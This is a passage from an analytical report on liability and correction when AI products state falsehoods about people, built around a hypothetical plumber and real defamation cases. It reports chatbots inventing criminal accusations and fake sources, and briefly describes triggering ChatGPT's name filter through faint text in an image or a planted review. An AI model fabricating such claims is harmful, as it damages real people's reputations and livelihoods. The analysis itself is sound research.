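Suppose the integrator runs a claim checker on every paragraph, and the one about John Doe passes. It is accurate and includes both a former client's 2019 accusation of fraud and the fact that no court convicted him. The integrator also sells its summaries to a home-repairs marketplace, whose app has room for only one short line, so the marketplace's software cuts the paragraph to "Plumber, Springfield. Fraud case, 2019." Both companies think the text has been checked, but nobody has checked the shortened version, which omits the lack of a conviction.

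A checksum, like the one used to verify a copied file, could keep the app from displaying text that was changed after it was checked. The integrator would compute a checksum for each paragraph that passed, and the app would display only text with a matching checksum. The marketplace would then have to show the whole paragraph or send its shortened version back for another check.

A paragraph can also become false without anyone editing it. Generating and checking text costs money, so a tool may store the result and show it to everyone who asks about Doe for the next six months. If a court really had convicted him and an appeal court then overturned the conviction, the stored paragraph would be out of date even though it had passed its check. The integrator can limit this by making any paragraph that contains an accusation expire early.

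### Evidence held by a company that doesn't check

Many integrators would buy court records from a data supplier rather than collect them. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* points out that data suppliers have a significant indirect influence on the results, whether or not they work directly with the models.

Suppose the supplier's record of the other John Doe, the one with the conviction, includes his date of birth. To save space, the integrator's software pastes only the name, charge and year into the request. The API provider's grounding check accepts the claim in the reply because the document reports a conviction. The API provider can't tell the two men apart without the date of birth, and the supplier, which has it, never sees the reply.

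This gap is easy to close once someone notices it. The integrator can keep the identifying details attached to each record and refuse to treat a record without them as evidence for an accusation.

### Instructions that companies hide from each other

A model's developer often writes a system prompt, and the integrator adds its own instructions on top. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) explains that the companies adding these layers generally can't see each other's text and that users see none of it, which the paper connects with the accountability horizon. Asking the model for its instructions doesn't reliably reveal them. One system prompt that Microsoft suggests to its customers tells the model to decline such requests because its rules are "confidential and permanent".

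Two instructions that are reasonable separately can cause errors together. The developer's instructions might tell the model to answer directly and avoid unhelpful refusals, while the reputation tool's instructions ask for "any legal trouble". Together they make the model more likely to report legal trouble even when it has found none. The integrator could discover this by testing, but the test results would become unreliable if the developer later changed its hidden instructions. The API provider's servers process all the layers together, but its staff may have no reason to read them until someone complains.

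Neumann and colleagues told six commercial models about the user's demographic group, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, to measure how much the position of the information matters. All six described demographic groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt. The experiment concerned bias, not false accusations, and the researchers could edit only the integrator's layer because they couldn't access the developers' own prompts. But the results do show that text hidden from users can change an answer in ways they can't detect.

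### Records split between companies

Suppose a customer sends Doe a screenshot of the false conviction. Doe can't tell from the sentence where the error arose, because different faults can produce the same words. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* identifies this as a general obstacle to tracing faults in AI supply chains. To find the source, someone has to compare records from different stages.

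| Cause of the false sentence | What would show it | Who has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model invented the conviction | Retrieved documents with no conviction, next to a reply that reports one | API provider or integrator, if it kept both |
| The record belongs to another John Doe | The full court record, with a birth date or address | Data supplier, and the integrator if it kept those details |
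| The trimming software removed a qualification | The model's reply, next to the displayed text | Integrator, if it kept the reply; otherwise the two companies together |

The API provider can make this comparison easier by attaching a number to every reply. If the integrator stores that number with the displayed text, both companies can later find their records of the same event. They also have to keep those records long enough, because Doe may learn about the sentence months after the customer read it.

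The developer's training data would probably help least. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a complaint from someone who had asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used in training. OpenAI replied that its training data had no index by person, and that searching for a specific identifier, such as an email address, wouldn't find every mention of someone. It searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. The person made the request in June 2023, and the regulator closed the file in May 2025.

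Doe may also have trouble finding out which companies to ask. A company may not disclose whose model its product runs on, and even Cen and colleagues' large map of the industry omits private deals because it relies on public documents.

### Complaints that reach the wrong company

If Doe complains to the developer, it can't remove another man's record from the integrator's database. The API provider can block some replies but can't repair the trimming software. The integrator can remove the record and repair the software, but it can't correct the model's tendency to invent convictions or control other tools that repeat the accusation. By contrast, the Munich publishers who complained to Google about its AI Overviews had only one company to contact.

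Even the right company may investigate the complaint and find nothing. Binns and Edwards (2024) explain in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* that a language model chooses words partly at random, and that small changes in a question can produce quite different answers. Suppose the model invents Doe's conviction in 2 percent of its replies. An employee who asks about him 20 times has a 67 percent chance of seeing no error, and would need about 150 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Yet if 50 customers a year ask about Doe, on average one of them will read the accusation.

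The same falsehood can also appear in products from different companies. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024), a law professor at George Washington University, describes how ChatGPT invented a claim that he had sexually harassed someone on a student trip to Alaska. The trip never took place, and the Washington Post article that ChatGPT cited didn't exist. When the newspaper investigated, it found that Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, repeated the accusation. Correcting ChatGPT alone would not have corrected Bing. Turley says OpenAI never contacted him.

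### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't say the name "David Mayer". They found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), a fixed filter ended the chat with an error message whenever one of these names came up. 404 Media found that "David Mayer" caused the error even when a user wrote the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to reverse it, which suggests that the filter checked replies as well as prompts.

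Hood, an Australian mayor who had exposed corporate misconduct, was probably the first person whose name ChatGPT blocked. After ChatGPT falsely said that he had gone to prison for bribery, he threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements. By the middle of that year, ChatGPT was blocking his name altogether.

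The reasons for the other names are less certain. Turley had written publicly about the false accusation, and Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had explained online how to demand that OpenAI delete a person's data. But Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, had made no such complaint and didn't know why his name was on the list, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*. Nobody had an explanation for Faber, a television presenter. The filter did not block the name of Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation. OpenAI explained only the block on Mayer. It said one of its tools had flagged his name by mistake, and it removed the block in early December.

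The filter applied only to ChatGPT. Ars Technica and Willison (2024) both report that the names had no effect on OpenAI's API, and Ars Technica found the same for OpenAI's test site for developers. OpenAI runs both ChatGPT and the API, so it could have filtered the API too. A reputation tool built on the API could still have displayed the harassment story about Turley while ChatGPT refused to mention him. The tool's makers would have had no warning, since users had to discover the blocked names by trial and error. Anyone who used ChatGPT to test whether OpenAI had dealt with the accusation would have been misled.

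The filter also affected people who had nothing to do with the complaints. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who couldn't use ChatGPT to sort a class list because one pupil was called David Mayer. Strangers could also trigger the filter deliberately. Riley Goodside, an engineer at the data company Scale AI, hid the name in faint type in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. A website could stop ChatGPT from processing its pages by including a blocked name in the text. If the reputation tool had a similar filter, one of Doe's competitors could make his page fail by putting a blocked name in a customer review.

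No published test since December 2024 appears to show whether the other five names still stop ChatGPT. OpenAI now has a formal procedure for such requests. Its help page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains that some privacy laws may allow people to have inaccurate information about them kept out of ChatGPT's responses. The request form is called "Remove my personal data from ChatGPT responses", so a successful request may not change what other companies' products display.

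OpenAI's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms, invites people to request a correction, but OpenAI may not be able to correct the model. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), by the European privacy organisation noyb, describes a public figure who asked OpenAI to correct a false date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't, and that it could block the date only by blocking everything else about him too. noyb complained to the Austrian regulator, which passed the case to Ireland. noyb's page on the case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending 19 months after the complaint.

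### Google's withdrawal of Gemma from AI Studio

Google faced a similar complaint about Gemma, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. US Senator Marsha Blackburn found that when someone asked Gemma whether anyone had accused her of rape, it invented an accusation and links to news articles about it. She published a letter to Google's chief executive at the end of October 2025. Hours later, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, according to the Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*.

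The removal changed little for companies already using Gemma. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reported that developers could still reach the model through an API. Google explained that it had never intended Gemma for factual questions from consumers.

*Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) quotes a second letter from Blackburn, dated 21 November. She wrote that Google had called such fabrications unavoidable in all language models and had said that removing Gemma from AI Studio was enough. She objected that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. She also wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, though that figure probably counts downloads rather than people.

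Blackburn was right about how far the remedy reached. Google could remove the model from its own website and close its API, but it could not recall copies from other companies' computers. If the reputation tool ran on one of those copies, the integrator would have had to hear about the problem and fix it without Google's help.

Her other main argument is weaker. She asked Gemini, Google's main model, the same question, and it didn't invent an accusation. She concluded that Google knew how to prevent the error and had chosen to release Gemma without the necessary safeguards. One question can't show how often either model invents accusations. Some of the protection around Gemini may also come from Google's own filters and web searches, which a downloaded model lacks. But the comparison does support the narrower criticism that if Google knew Gemma was unsuitable for factual questions, it had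 good reason not to offer it on a website where anyone could ask one.

### Four ways to correct a known falsehood

Once a company knows the accusation against Doe is false, it can act on his name, the accusation, the source or the model.

| | Who can do it | How far it reaches | What it wrongly suppresses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block the name | Integrator, in its own product; API provider, for all its customers | Any text with the name, wherever the filter runs | Everything else about Doe and about people who share his name |
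| Block the claim by meaning | Integrator, in its own product; API provider, for all its customers | Most rewordings of the claim, wherever the filter runs | Some denials of the claim, and true reports about a namesake |
| Remove the source | Integrator, from its searches; developer, from future training | Answers that depended on that source | Anything true and useful in the source |
| Change the model | Developer, or anyone with the weights | Every product that adopts the new version | Unrelated knowledge that the change damages |

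A name filter is quick to install, which makes it tempting in an emergency. Binns and Edwards warn that it blocks too much and can also miss other ways of referring to a person. For example, "the plumber on Elm Street" would pass a filter for "John Doe". A company can also use the system prompt to tell the model not to discuss certain names, but the model may not always follow the instruction.

To block a claim by meaning, the integrator stores the falsehood as a complete statement, such as "A court convicted John Doe, the Springfield plumber with licence 4471, of fraud." Before displaying a paragraph about Doe, the integrator uses a language model to check whether the paragraph states or implies this. The filter can then block "Doe served time for swindling a client" while letting reviews of his work through. Hood apparently asked for something close to this, since he complained about particular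 false statements.

As a rough guide, the best judge model in Monperrus's test, which also used a list of known falsehoods, found 87.5 percent of them. At that rate, a falsehood that appeared in 2 percent of replies would reach customers in only 0.25 percent. If 50 customers a year asked about Doe, one customer would read the falsehood about every eight years instead of every year.

This kind of filter still needs the licence number to tell Doe from his namesake, and it may block some sentences that deny the accusation. The integrator should also review the stored statement from time to time, in case a court later convicts Doe. If the API provider runs the filter, it can protect people across all its customers' products without sending those customers a list of accusations, which would spread the falsehood further.

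Removing a source works when the source caused the error. If the tool attached another man's court record to Doe, the integrator can detach it. The integrator shouldn't delete the record, because it is accurate and a customer may be considering hiring the other man. If the model invented the conviction, there is no source to remove.

The developer can also leave material out of future training. OpenAI promised the complainant in the Irish case that it would filter their verified personal data from future training runs. Filtering doesn't change a model already in use, and a filter that looks for an email address won't find a review that mentions Doe only by name.

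Adding a source can be more effective. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) describes how ChatGPT told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian user, that he had murdered two of his children and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The invented story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. It stopped appearing after OpenAI had ChatGPT search the web when users asked about a person. noyb warns that the false information may still be in the model, and a product that uses the same model without web search would lack this protection. Web search also helps only if it finds reliable pages about the person, and there are few about Doe.

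Changing the model itself is the most thorough remedy in principle. The developer can retrain it without certain documents, but this is expensive. Retraining is cheaper if the model was trained in separate segments, because the developer can redo only the segment that used the document. The developer can also try "unlearning", which adjusts a finished model to remove the influence of particular documents but tends to make it worse at other things. Binns and Edwards expect unlearning to have smaller drawbacks for people who appear in only a few documents.

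However, unlearning could be useless or even harmful for Doe. No training document caused the model to invent his conviction, so there may be no influence to remove. Removing what little information the model has about him may also make it more likely to invent something, unless its developer has trained it to say "I don't know".

Model editing replaces a fact instead of removing it. Researchers locate the part of the network that produces a statement such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", then change the weights there so that the model names a different city. In the work Binns and Edwards describe, the edit also changed the model's answers to questions that identified the tower without naming it, and a later version of the method could insert tens of thousands of facts. But edits can reduce performance elsewhere, and in 2024 Binns and Edwards considered the research to be at an early stage.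 An edit about "John Doe" would also need some way to distinguish between people with that name.

Developers could receive many requests to remove information about people from their models. Google handled about 3 million requests to remove search results about people in the first five years that Europeans could make them. Binns and Edwards therefore suggest that developers combine methods by filtering training data against a list of requests, processing unlearning in batches and using output filters as a backstop. Where complete removal would damage the model too much, they would reserve the stronger remedies for the more serious harms. A false claim that someone was convicted of a crime would presumably take priority over a wrong date of birth.

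### Correcting what a customer has already read

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* distinguishes four responses to a harm. Recourse stops it, repair corrects it, reparation compensates the injured person, and prevention acts before the harm occurs. ChatGPT's name filter provided recourse because it stopped further false statements about Hood in the app, but it didn't correct what users had already read.

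The paper also argues that the balance of power in a supply chain affects which remedies people get. The two cases here are consistent with that. Blackburn got a response from Google within hours, and Hood got one from OpenAI after threatening to sue. A plumber without a lawyer or a public following has less reason to expect a reply from either company.

Blocking a claim, removing a source and changing a model affect only future answers. By the time Doe complains, a customer may already have read that he is a convicted fraudster and hired someone else. The integrator is best placed to reach that customer, provided it recorded who saw the paragraph. The reputation tool could send a correction to everyone who had looked Doe up, whereas a newspaper has to print one and hope that the right readers notice it.

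Keeping a list of who searched for whom intrudes on people's privacy, so the integrator should delete it after a fixed period. The list would also help Doe prove that customers had read the accusation and that he had lost work because of it, so the integrator has a reason not to keep one.

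## How courts have treated false statements by AI systems

Someone who can't get a false statement corrected can sue. Courts have decided only a few such cases, and most defendants had built both the model and the product, so the rulings give little guidance on dividing liability between companies. But they show how judges treat warnings, complaints and the chance to check an answer against its sources.

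| Case | What the AI product stated | Defendant's role | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia, 2025) | A radio host stood accused of embezzlement | Developed the model and ran the chatbot | Judgment for OpenAI |
| Two publishers v. Google (Munich, 2026) | The publishers were running scams | Developed the model and ran the search engine | Google must stop making most of the claims; it plans to appeal |
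| Starbuck v. Google (Delaware, 2026) | An activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Developed the models and ran the chatbots | The case may proceed; no finding of liability |
| Consumer association v. beauty clinic (Hamm, 2026) | The clinic's two directors were medical specialists | Integrator | The clinic must stop making the claims; it may appeal |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada (Canada, 2024) | A passenger could claim a discount after buying a full-price ticket | Ran the chatbot on its website | The airline had to pay |

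### A reader who didn't believe the answer

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT eventually generated a summary that named the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzling the group's money. It had invented the accusation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court decided for OpenAI without a trial. The media-law blog Inforrm identifies three grounds for the decision, each sufficient by itself.

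The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as a statement of fact. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists the circumstances behind the ruling. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it couldn't open the document he had linked to, and OpenAI's terms of use warned of inaccurate output. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. He had a copy of the real complaint and established within about 90 minutes that the summary was wrong.

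The court also found no fault on OpenAI's part, rejecting the argument that releasing software capable of hallucinating is enough to show negligence or actual malice. OpenAI had presented expert evidence of its work to reduce hallucinations, and there was no evidence that it knew this particular output was false. Walters testified that he had suffered no actual loss, and the court decided that he couldn't recover presumed or punitive damages either.

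John Doe would have a stronger case on two of these points. His customer had no court file to compare with the paragraph, and Doe lost a job because of what it said. The finding on fault would be harder for him to overcome. If general efforts to reduce hallucinations count as reasonable care, a company could meet the standard without ever checking whether accusations against named people are true. But this finding comes from a single trial court and rests on the evidence in that case. Another court could expect more of a tool built to report on people's reputations than of a general chatbot.

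### Google's responsibility for its AI Overviews

On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". It described subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent changes of name, and advised readers not to pay unjustified bills. The first source it listed, a law firm's warning about other companies, didn't mention the publisher.

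The publisher and a subsidiary asked Munich Regional Court I (2026) for an interim injunction, a provisional order to stop. Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information. Under earlier German rulings, a search engine that lists links only has to act when someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews, and on 28 May it ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000.

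The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements. The overviews answered the question with a "yes", arranged the material under their own headings and gave advice. More importantly, they contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, including the supposed connection between the publishers and the companies in the law firm's warning. Google had chosen to offer the feature, and nobody else could influence its algorithms. The publishers also had no other party to sue, because the linked websites had never made the claims. The earlier rulings had protected search engines partly because the internet is hardly usable without them, whereas people can manage without overviews.

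The publishers wanted an order to stop, not money. German law doesn't require fault for such an order, so they avoided one of the obstacles that had defeated Walters. A similar order would help Doe with future customers but wouldn't compensate him for the job he had already lost.

The judgment also records what happened when the publishers complained:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 20 and 26 January | Searches return the two disputed overviews |
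| 2 February | The publishers' lawyers send Google a letter and an email. Google replies that it can't process complaints sent to that address, and the publishers resubmit theirs through its online form |
| 10 February | Another search returns a similar overview, according to the publishers |
| 24 February | Google asks for more information |
| Before the judgment | New overviews appear, telling readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company |
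| 28 May | The court grants the injunction |

The court did not decide whether Google had to check such texts before anyone complained, because the publishers clearly had complained. It held that once someone complains, Google's duty is not limited to obvious violations. The court reasoned that Google could compare an overview with its source pages without contacting their owners, yet had not done so even after the complaints. This comparison is in effect a grounding check, and it would have had a good chance of catching the false statements here, because the main source was about different companies.

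By the time of the hearing, the disputed texts no longer appeared. The court granted the injunction anyway, because the algorithms might produce them again and Google hadn't signed a binding promise to pay a penalty if that happened.

### What the publishers didn't win

The publishers lost on two statements, one of which was that they worked with a debt-collection agency. The court required Google to prove that seriously damaging factual claims were true, and anonymous customer reviews weren't sufficient proof. But it didn't consider working with a debt collector damaging enough for that rule to apply, so the publishers had to show that the statement was false. Their affidavit didn't mention the agency.

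The other statement was that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court held that neither overview contained this. That is puzzling, because the first overview, as the judgment reproduces it, ends by describing a "known scheme" in almost the same words. The court may have thought the words described the scheme and not the publishers. It held that readers might at most draw that conclusion themselves. German law bans an implied claim only if it is factual and readers can hardly avoid inferring it. Doe could therefore struggle to stop a paragraph that only hints at fraud by placing two true sentences side by side.

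The publishers had more success with the overview's opening sentence. The court classified "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a false statement of fact, but still banned the sentence because the opinion rested mainly on the false connection with other companies.

Google said in June that it would appeal, as Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported. The appeal court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

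### Other disputes over search summaries

A Frankfurt court had considered a surgeon's complaint about an AI Overview in September 2025. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, it accepted that a false overview could in principle be unlawful under competition law. It dismissed the case because the overview turned out not to be false. Later that month, a Hamburg court applied personality rights, the area of law used in Munich, to a chatbot's fabrication, according to Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*

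A Berlin court took a different view on 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court held that users understand AI summaries as information drawn from other websites, so it didn't treat them as the search engine's own commercial communication. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the two rulings don't directly contradict each other. The Berlin reasoning seems sensible when a summary faithfully repeats what websites say, but it is much less convincing when the false statement appears on no website, as in Munich.

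In the United States, Wolf River Electric is still waiting for a ruling in its lawsuit against Google over the false AI Overview about it. The company sued in March 2025 and claims between $110 million and $210 million. In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to the Minnesota state courts. Quinn Emanuel contrasts it with Walters's case because the overview's readers were ordinary members of the public, the overview cited sources that made it look reliable, and customers cancelled contracts. The case could test what happens when readers believe a false answer and act on it.

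### Starbuck's case against Google

In a complaint to the Delaware Superior Court, Robby Starbuck alleges that Google spread lies about him through its AI products for nearly two years. Some of the alleged outputs came with invented court documents and nonexistent sources. He also alleges that he notified Google several times and that it did nothing.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that Starbuck hadn't identified an audience that relied on the outputs, and that its products warned users of possible mistakes. His complaint mentions a mothers' group that read such outputs while deciding whether to support his business plans. On 24 July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion, so the case can proceed. The court hasn't decided whether Google is liable, or what difference its warnings or Starbuck's notices make.

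According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but relied on ordinary defamation precedents at this stage. She also declined to rule out Starbuck's theory that Google had deliberately built a bias against him into its model. Starbuck says he learned of this bias from the chatbot itself, which is weak evidence because a chatbot can invent an account of its own programming just as it can invent a criminal conviction. Google's internal documents, which Starbuck can now seek, would be a much better test.

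### When the defendant didn't build the chatbot

The court case closest to the reputation tool's situation involved a German beauty clinic. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on the clinic's website whether its two directors, known publicly as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They weren't, but the chatbot said yes and offered an appointment. In reply to two further questions, it gave them specialist titles that don't exist.

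A consumer association sued the clinic for unfair competition, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the clinic on 12 May 2026. The clinic had said that another company, Curia Consulting, developed, configured and trained the chatbot using only accurate text from the clinic. It had also argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the error.

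None of this helped the clinic. The court treated the chatbot as a technical tool that the clinic used to communicate with patients, and held the clinic responsible for its contractor's work. The clinic's easy fix showed that it controlled the chatbot. After the complaint, it had the chatbot switched off, then added an instruction to answer questions about specialists neutrally and a filter that suppressed the word "specialist".

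The court would have expected these precautions before launch. Patients considering cosmetic treatment would obviously ask about qualifications, and a careful company would have anticipated that the chatbot might make up an answer. By the same reasoning, the reputation tool's maker should expect invented convictions, since its prompt asks for "any legal trouble". But the clinic's filter isn't a model for other integrators, because the clinic also employed doctors who were specialists, and a filter on that word presumably stops the chatbot from saying so.

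The ruling is a limited guide to Doe's case. It concerned flattering claims about the clinic's own directors, which the clinic could have checked by asking them. The association sued only the clinic, so the court didn't decide what duties Curia Consulting or the developer of the underlying model had. The court also left open whether a company is liable for false replies that a user provokes with a leading question. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment wasn't final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

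DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares this ruling with a 2024 Canadian decision. Air Canada's chatbot had told a passenger named Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount later. The airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for them, regardless of who had built the chatbot, and ordered it to pay compensation.

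An American lawsuit could have tested the legal position of an integrator whose product defames someone. Microsoft's Bing, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, treated Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, and Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, as the same person. Quinn Emanuel quotes the summary, which introduced the educator and then continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". The same error threatens Doe. But the educator sued only Microsoft, and in October 2024 the court sent the dispute to arbitration, which may never produce a published decision.

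No published ruling appears to divide liability for one false statement among a developer, an API provider and an integrator. The Hamm and Air Canada decisions suggest that a company will have difficulty blaming the software for a false statement on its website. They don't show whether the company can recover its losses from the software's suppliers.

### What a warning is worth

Warnings helped OpenAI in Georgia but have done little for defendants elsewhere. The outcomes probably differed because of what the readers knew. Riehl had seen ChatGPT make things up, had the real document and soon recognised the error. In the German and Canadian cases, the companies could argue only that readers might have discovered the truth by looking further.

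Google argued before Munich Regional Court I that people know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it through research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, because many people read no further. The overview was complete in itself and gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check it.

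The clinic made a similar argument, pointing out that its directors' profiles on the website were accurate. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm found no basis for assuming that consumers distrust chatbots, and thought many trust a computer's answer more than a person's. The Canadian tribunal likewise found Moffatt's reliance reasonable because, in a passage quoted by the German lawyer Bahr, Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of Air Canada's website was accurate and another was not.

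Both German courts noticed a tension in the companies' position. A company offers AI answers so that people don't have to do the research themselves, but the product would lose much of its purpose if everyone treated the answers as unreliable. This applies strongly to the reputation tool, whose customers pay for a summary so that they don't have to search court records.

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, give further reasons why readers believe false answers: chatbots are often right, their false reports of crimes contain the same kinds of detail as real ones, and many people don't know how the software works. People have become more familiar with chatbots since 2023, which weakens the last reason, but models have also improved, which strengthens the first. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" therefore seems unlikely to protect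 an integrator whose customers plainly rely on its answers. A specific warning beside the claim, such as "we found no court record of this conviction", would be more informative, but an integrator that has found no record should leave the conviction out.

### Complaints and feasible checks

In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed two ways to establish fault when a model generates a false accusation of a crime. The first starts with a complaint, since the company may not know that its software has produced one until the accused person reports it. If that person identifies the particular statement and shows that it is false, but the company lets the software repeat it, Volokh argues that even a public figure could prove actual malice, because the company now knows the statement is false.

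Quinn Emanuel notes that courts normally judge fault at the time of publication, which makes it difficult to rely on notice. A later complaint can't turn an innocent mistake into a knowing one. But an AI product republishes the statement each time it generates it for a new reader. If Doe complains on Monday and another customer reads about the false conviction on Friday, the integrator was warned before Friday's publication. Doe would still need evidence of that second publication. The Munich publishers' search of 10 February was useful because it gave them such evidence.

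Starbuck's case may show whether an American court accepts this theory. He had made a similar argument against Meta, whose chatbot falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, but they settled in August 2025. Walters's case didn't resolve the question either, because it concerned a single conversation.

Under Volokh's second proposal, which doesn't depend on a complaint, a private person could argue that the company was negligent because it left out a feasible precaution that would have prevented the error. His example is software that checks whether quoted words appear in the source they are attributed to and withholds those that don't. Such a check is inexpensive, and it removes few accurate statements as long as the software can read the source.

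A check on citations would probably have caught the nonexistent Washington Post article about Jonathan Turley and the invented news links about Marsha Blackburn. A check that tested only whether the cited article existed would have missed the error in the Munich overview, because the law firm's warning was real. Doe's paragraph might contain no quotation to check. For such errors, Volokh's argument depends on whether claim checkers are good enough, and cheap enough, that a reasonable company would use one. The measured catch rates support requiring a check on accusations, but they don't support treating every missed falsehood as proof of negligence.

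The Georgia court accepted OpenAI's overall work on hallucinations as evidence of care, whereas Volokh would ask whether a particular missing safeguard would have stopped the statement. His question suits an integrator better, because an integrator often leaves the model unchanged but chooses which checks to run. Doe could also answer it more easily, since he could name the missing check without knowing how OpenAI trains its models.

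### How the design affects liability

Henderson and colleagues argue that courts can't sensibly treat all language models alike, because a model's technical design affects both who created a statement and what the company could have done about it. They compare a basic model that relies only on its training with systems that retrieve documents, systems limited to quoting those documents, models trained further on human feedback, and systems that decline to answer when they lack the information.

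Suppose the reputation tool in Doe's case quotes a court record exactly and links to it. The court wrote the words, and the integrator's main contribution is choosing the record. If the tool instead generates "Doe is a convicted fraudster", the integrator is responsible for the wording and for any connection the model made between documents. The Munich court's main reasons for holding Google liable would apply to the generated sentence but hardly to the quotation.

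The choice of rule also affects what companies build. If a court held companies liable only when they edited the model's output, an integrator would have a reason not to correct it. If companies were liable for any falsehood regardless of their precautions, some might withdraw useful products. Henderson and colleagues therefore reject both general immunity and broad liability for AI output, and want the law to encourage specific technical improvements. This approach fits the evidence on checking quite well, but it requires judges to understand the products in some detail, and those details change quickly. In 2023, for example, GPT-3.5 falsely stated that a court had found Lemley liable for misappropriating trade secrets, while GPT-4 did not.

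### Free-speech objections

A company that fears lawsuits may suppress accurate statements along with false ones. American law requires public figures to prove actual malice partly for this reason, because publishers who had to pay for every honest mistake would avoid controversial subjects. Grünecker, a German law firm, likewise argues that AI providers have an incentive to moderate too much if the law treats every generated response as their own statement. ChatGPT has refused to mention several people by name, which is a crude form of such moderation.

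Liability after notice creates a problem because a complaint may be false. A plumber who really was convicted of fraud can send the integrator the same complaint as Doe. If the integrator can't tell which of them is right, its safest course is to delete both accusations, and customers lose a warning they needed. The Munich ruling increases the pressure to delete by requiring Google to investigate violations that aren't obvious. But limiting the duty to obvious violations would leave Doe unprotected, because nothing in the accusation itself shows that it is false.

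The integrator can reduce the conflict by asking for evidence. Doe could identify the statement and supply his licence number and the results of a search of the county's criminal records. While checking this evidence, the integrator could hide the accusation for a short, fixed period, and restore the accusation if the evidence supports it. This harms honest customers less than permanent deletion would, and gives a dishonest plumber less reason to complain.

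Munich Regional Court I gave Google's own freedom of expression little weight. It reasoned that an algorithm had produced the overview, that the overview did not express a conviction held by anyone at Google, and that offering it was mainly a business activity. One can object that readers benefit from an accurate warning regardless of who or what wrote it. The court acknowledged that many people may find overviews convenient but noted that they can still use the links. That answer is reasonable for a search engine, where the underlying pages remain available, but less satisfactory for a tool that finds and explains records most customers would never locate themselves.

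The objection is strongest when the disputed statement is true, or is an opinion based on true facts. The Munich overviews relied on a connection that Google couldn't substantiate, and readers gain nothing from a false warning. Summaries of genuine but unverified complaints are harder to judge. Google had found customer reviews complaining of poor service, but the court wouldn't accept them as proof of what the overview stated as fact. A more accurate summary would have been "Two reviewers wrote that the firm ignored their letters." That might also have been easier to defend, although German law can hold a company liable for spreading other people's false claims as well as for making its own.

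## How laws and contracts divide the duty

Most defendants in those cases ran the whole product themselves. When several companies build a product, laws and contracts have to divide the work of catching harmful output before anything goes wrong. They usually leave most of it to the integrator, and few require any company to check whether a statement about someone like John Doe is true.

### Providers and deployers under the EU's AI Act

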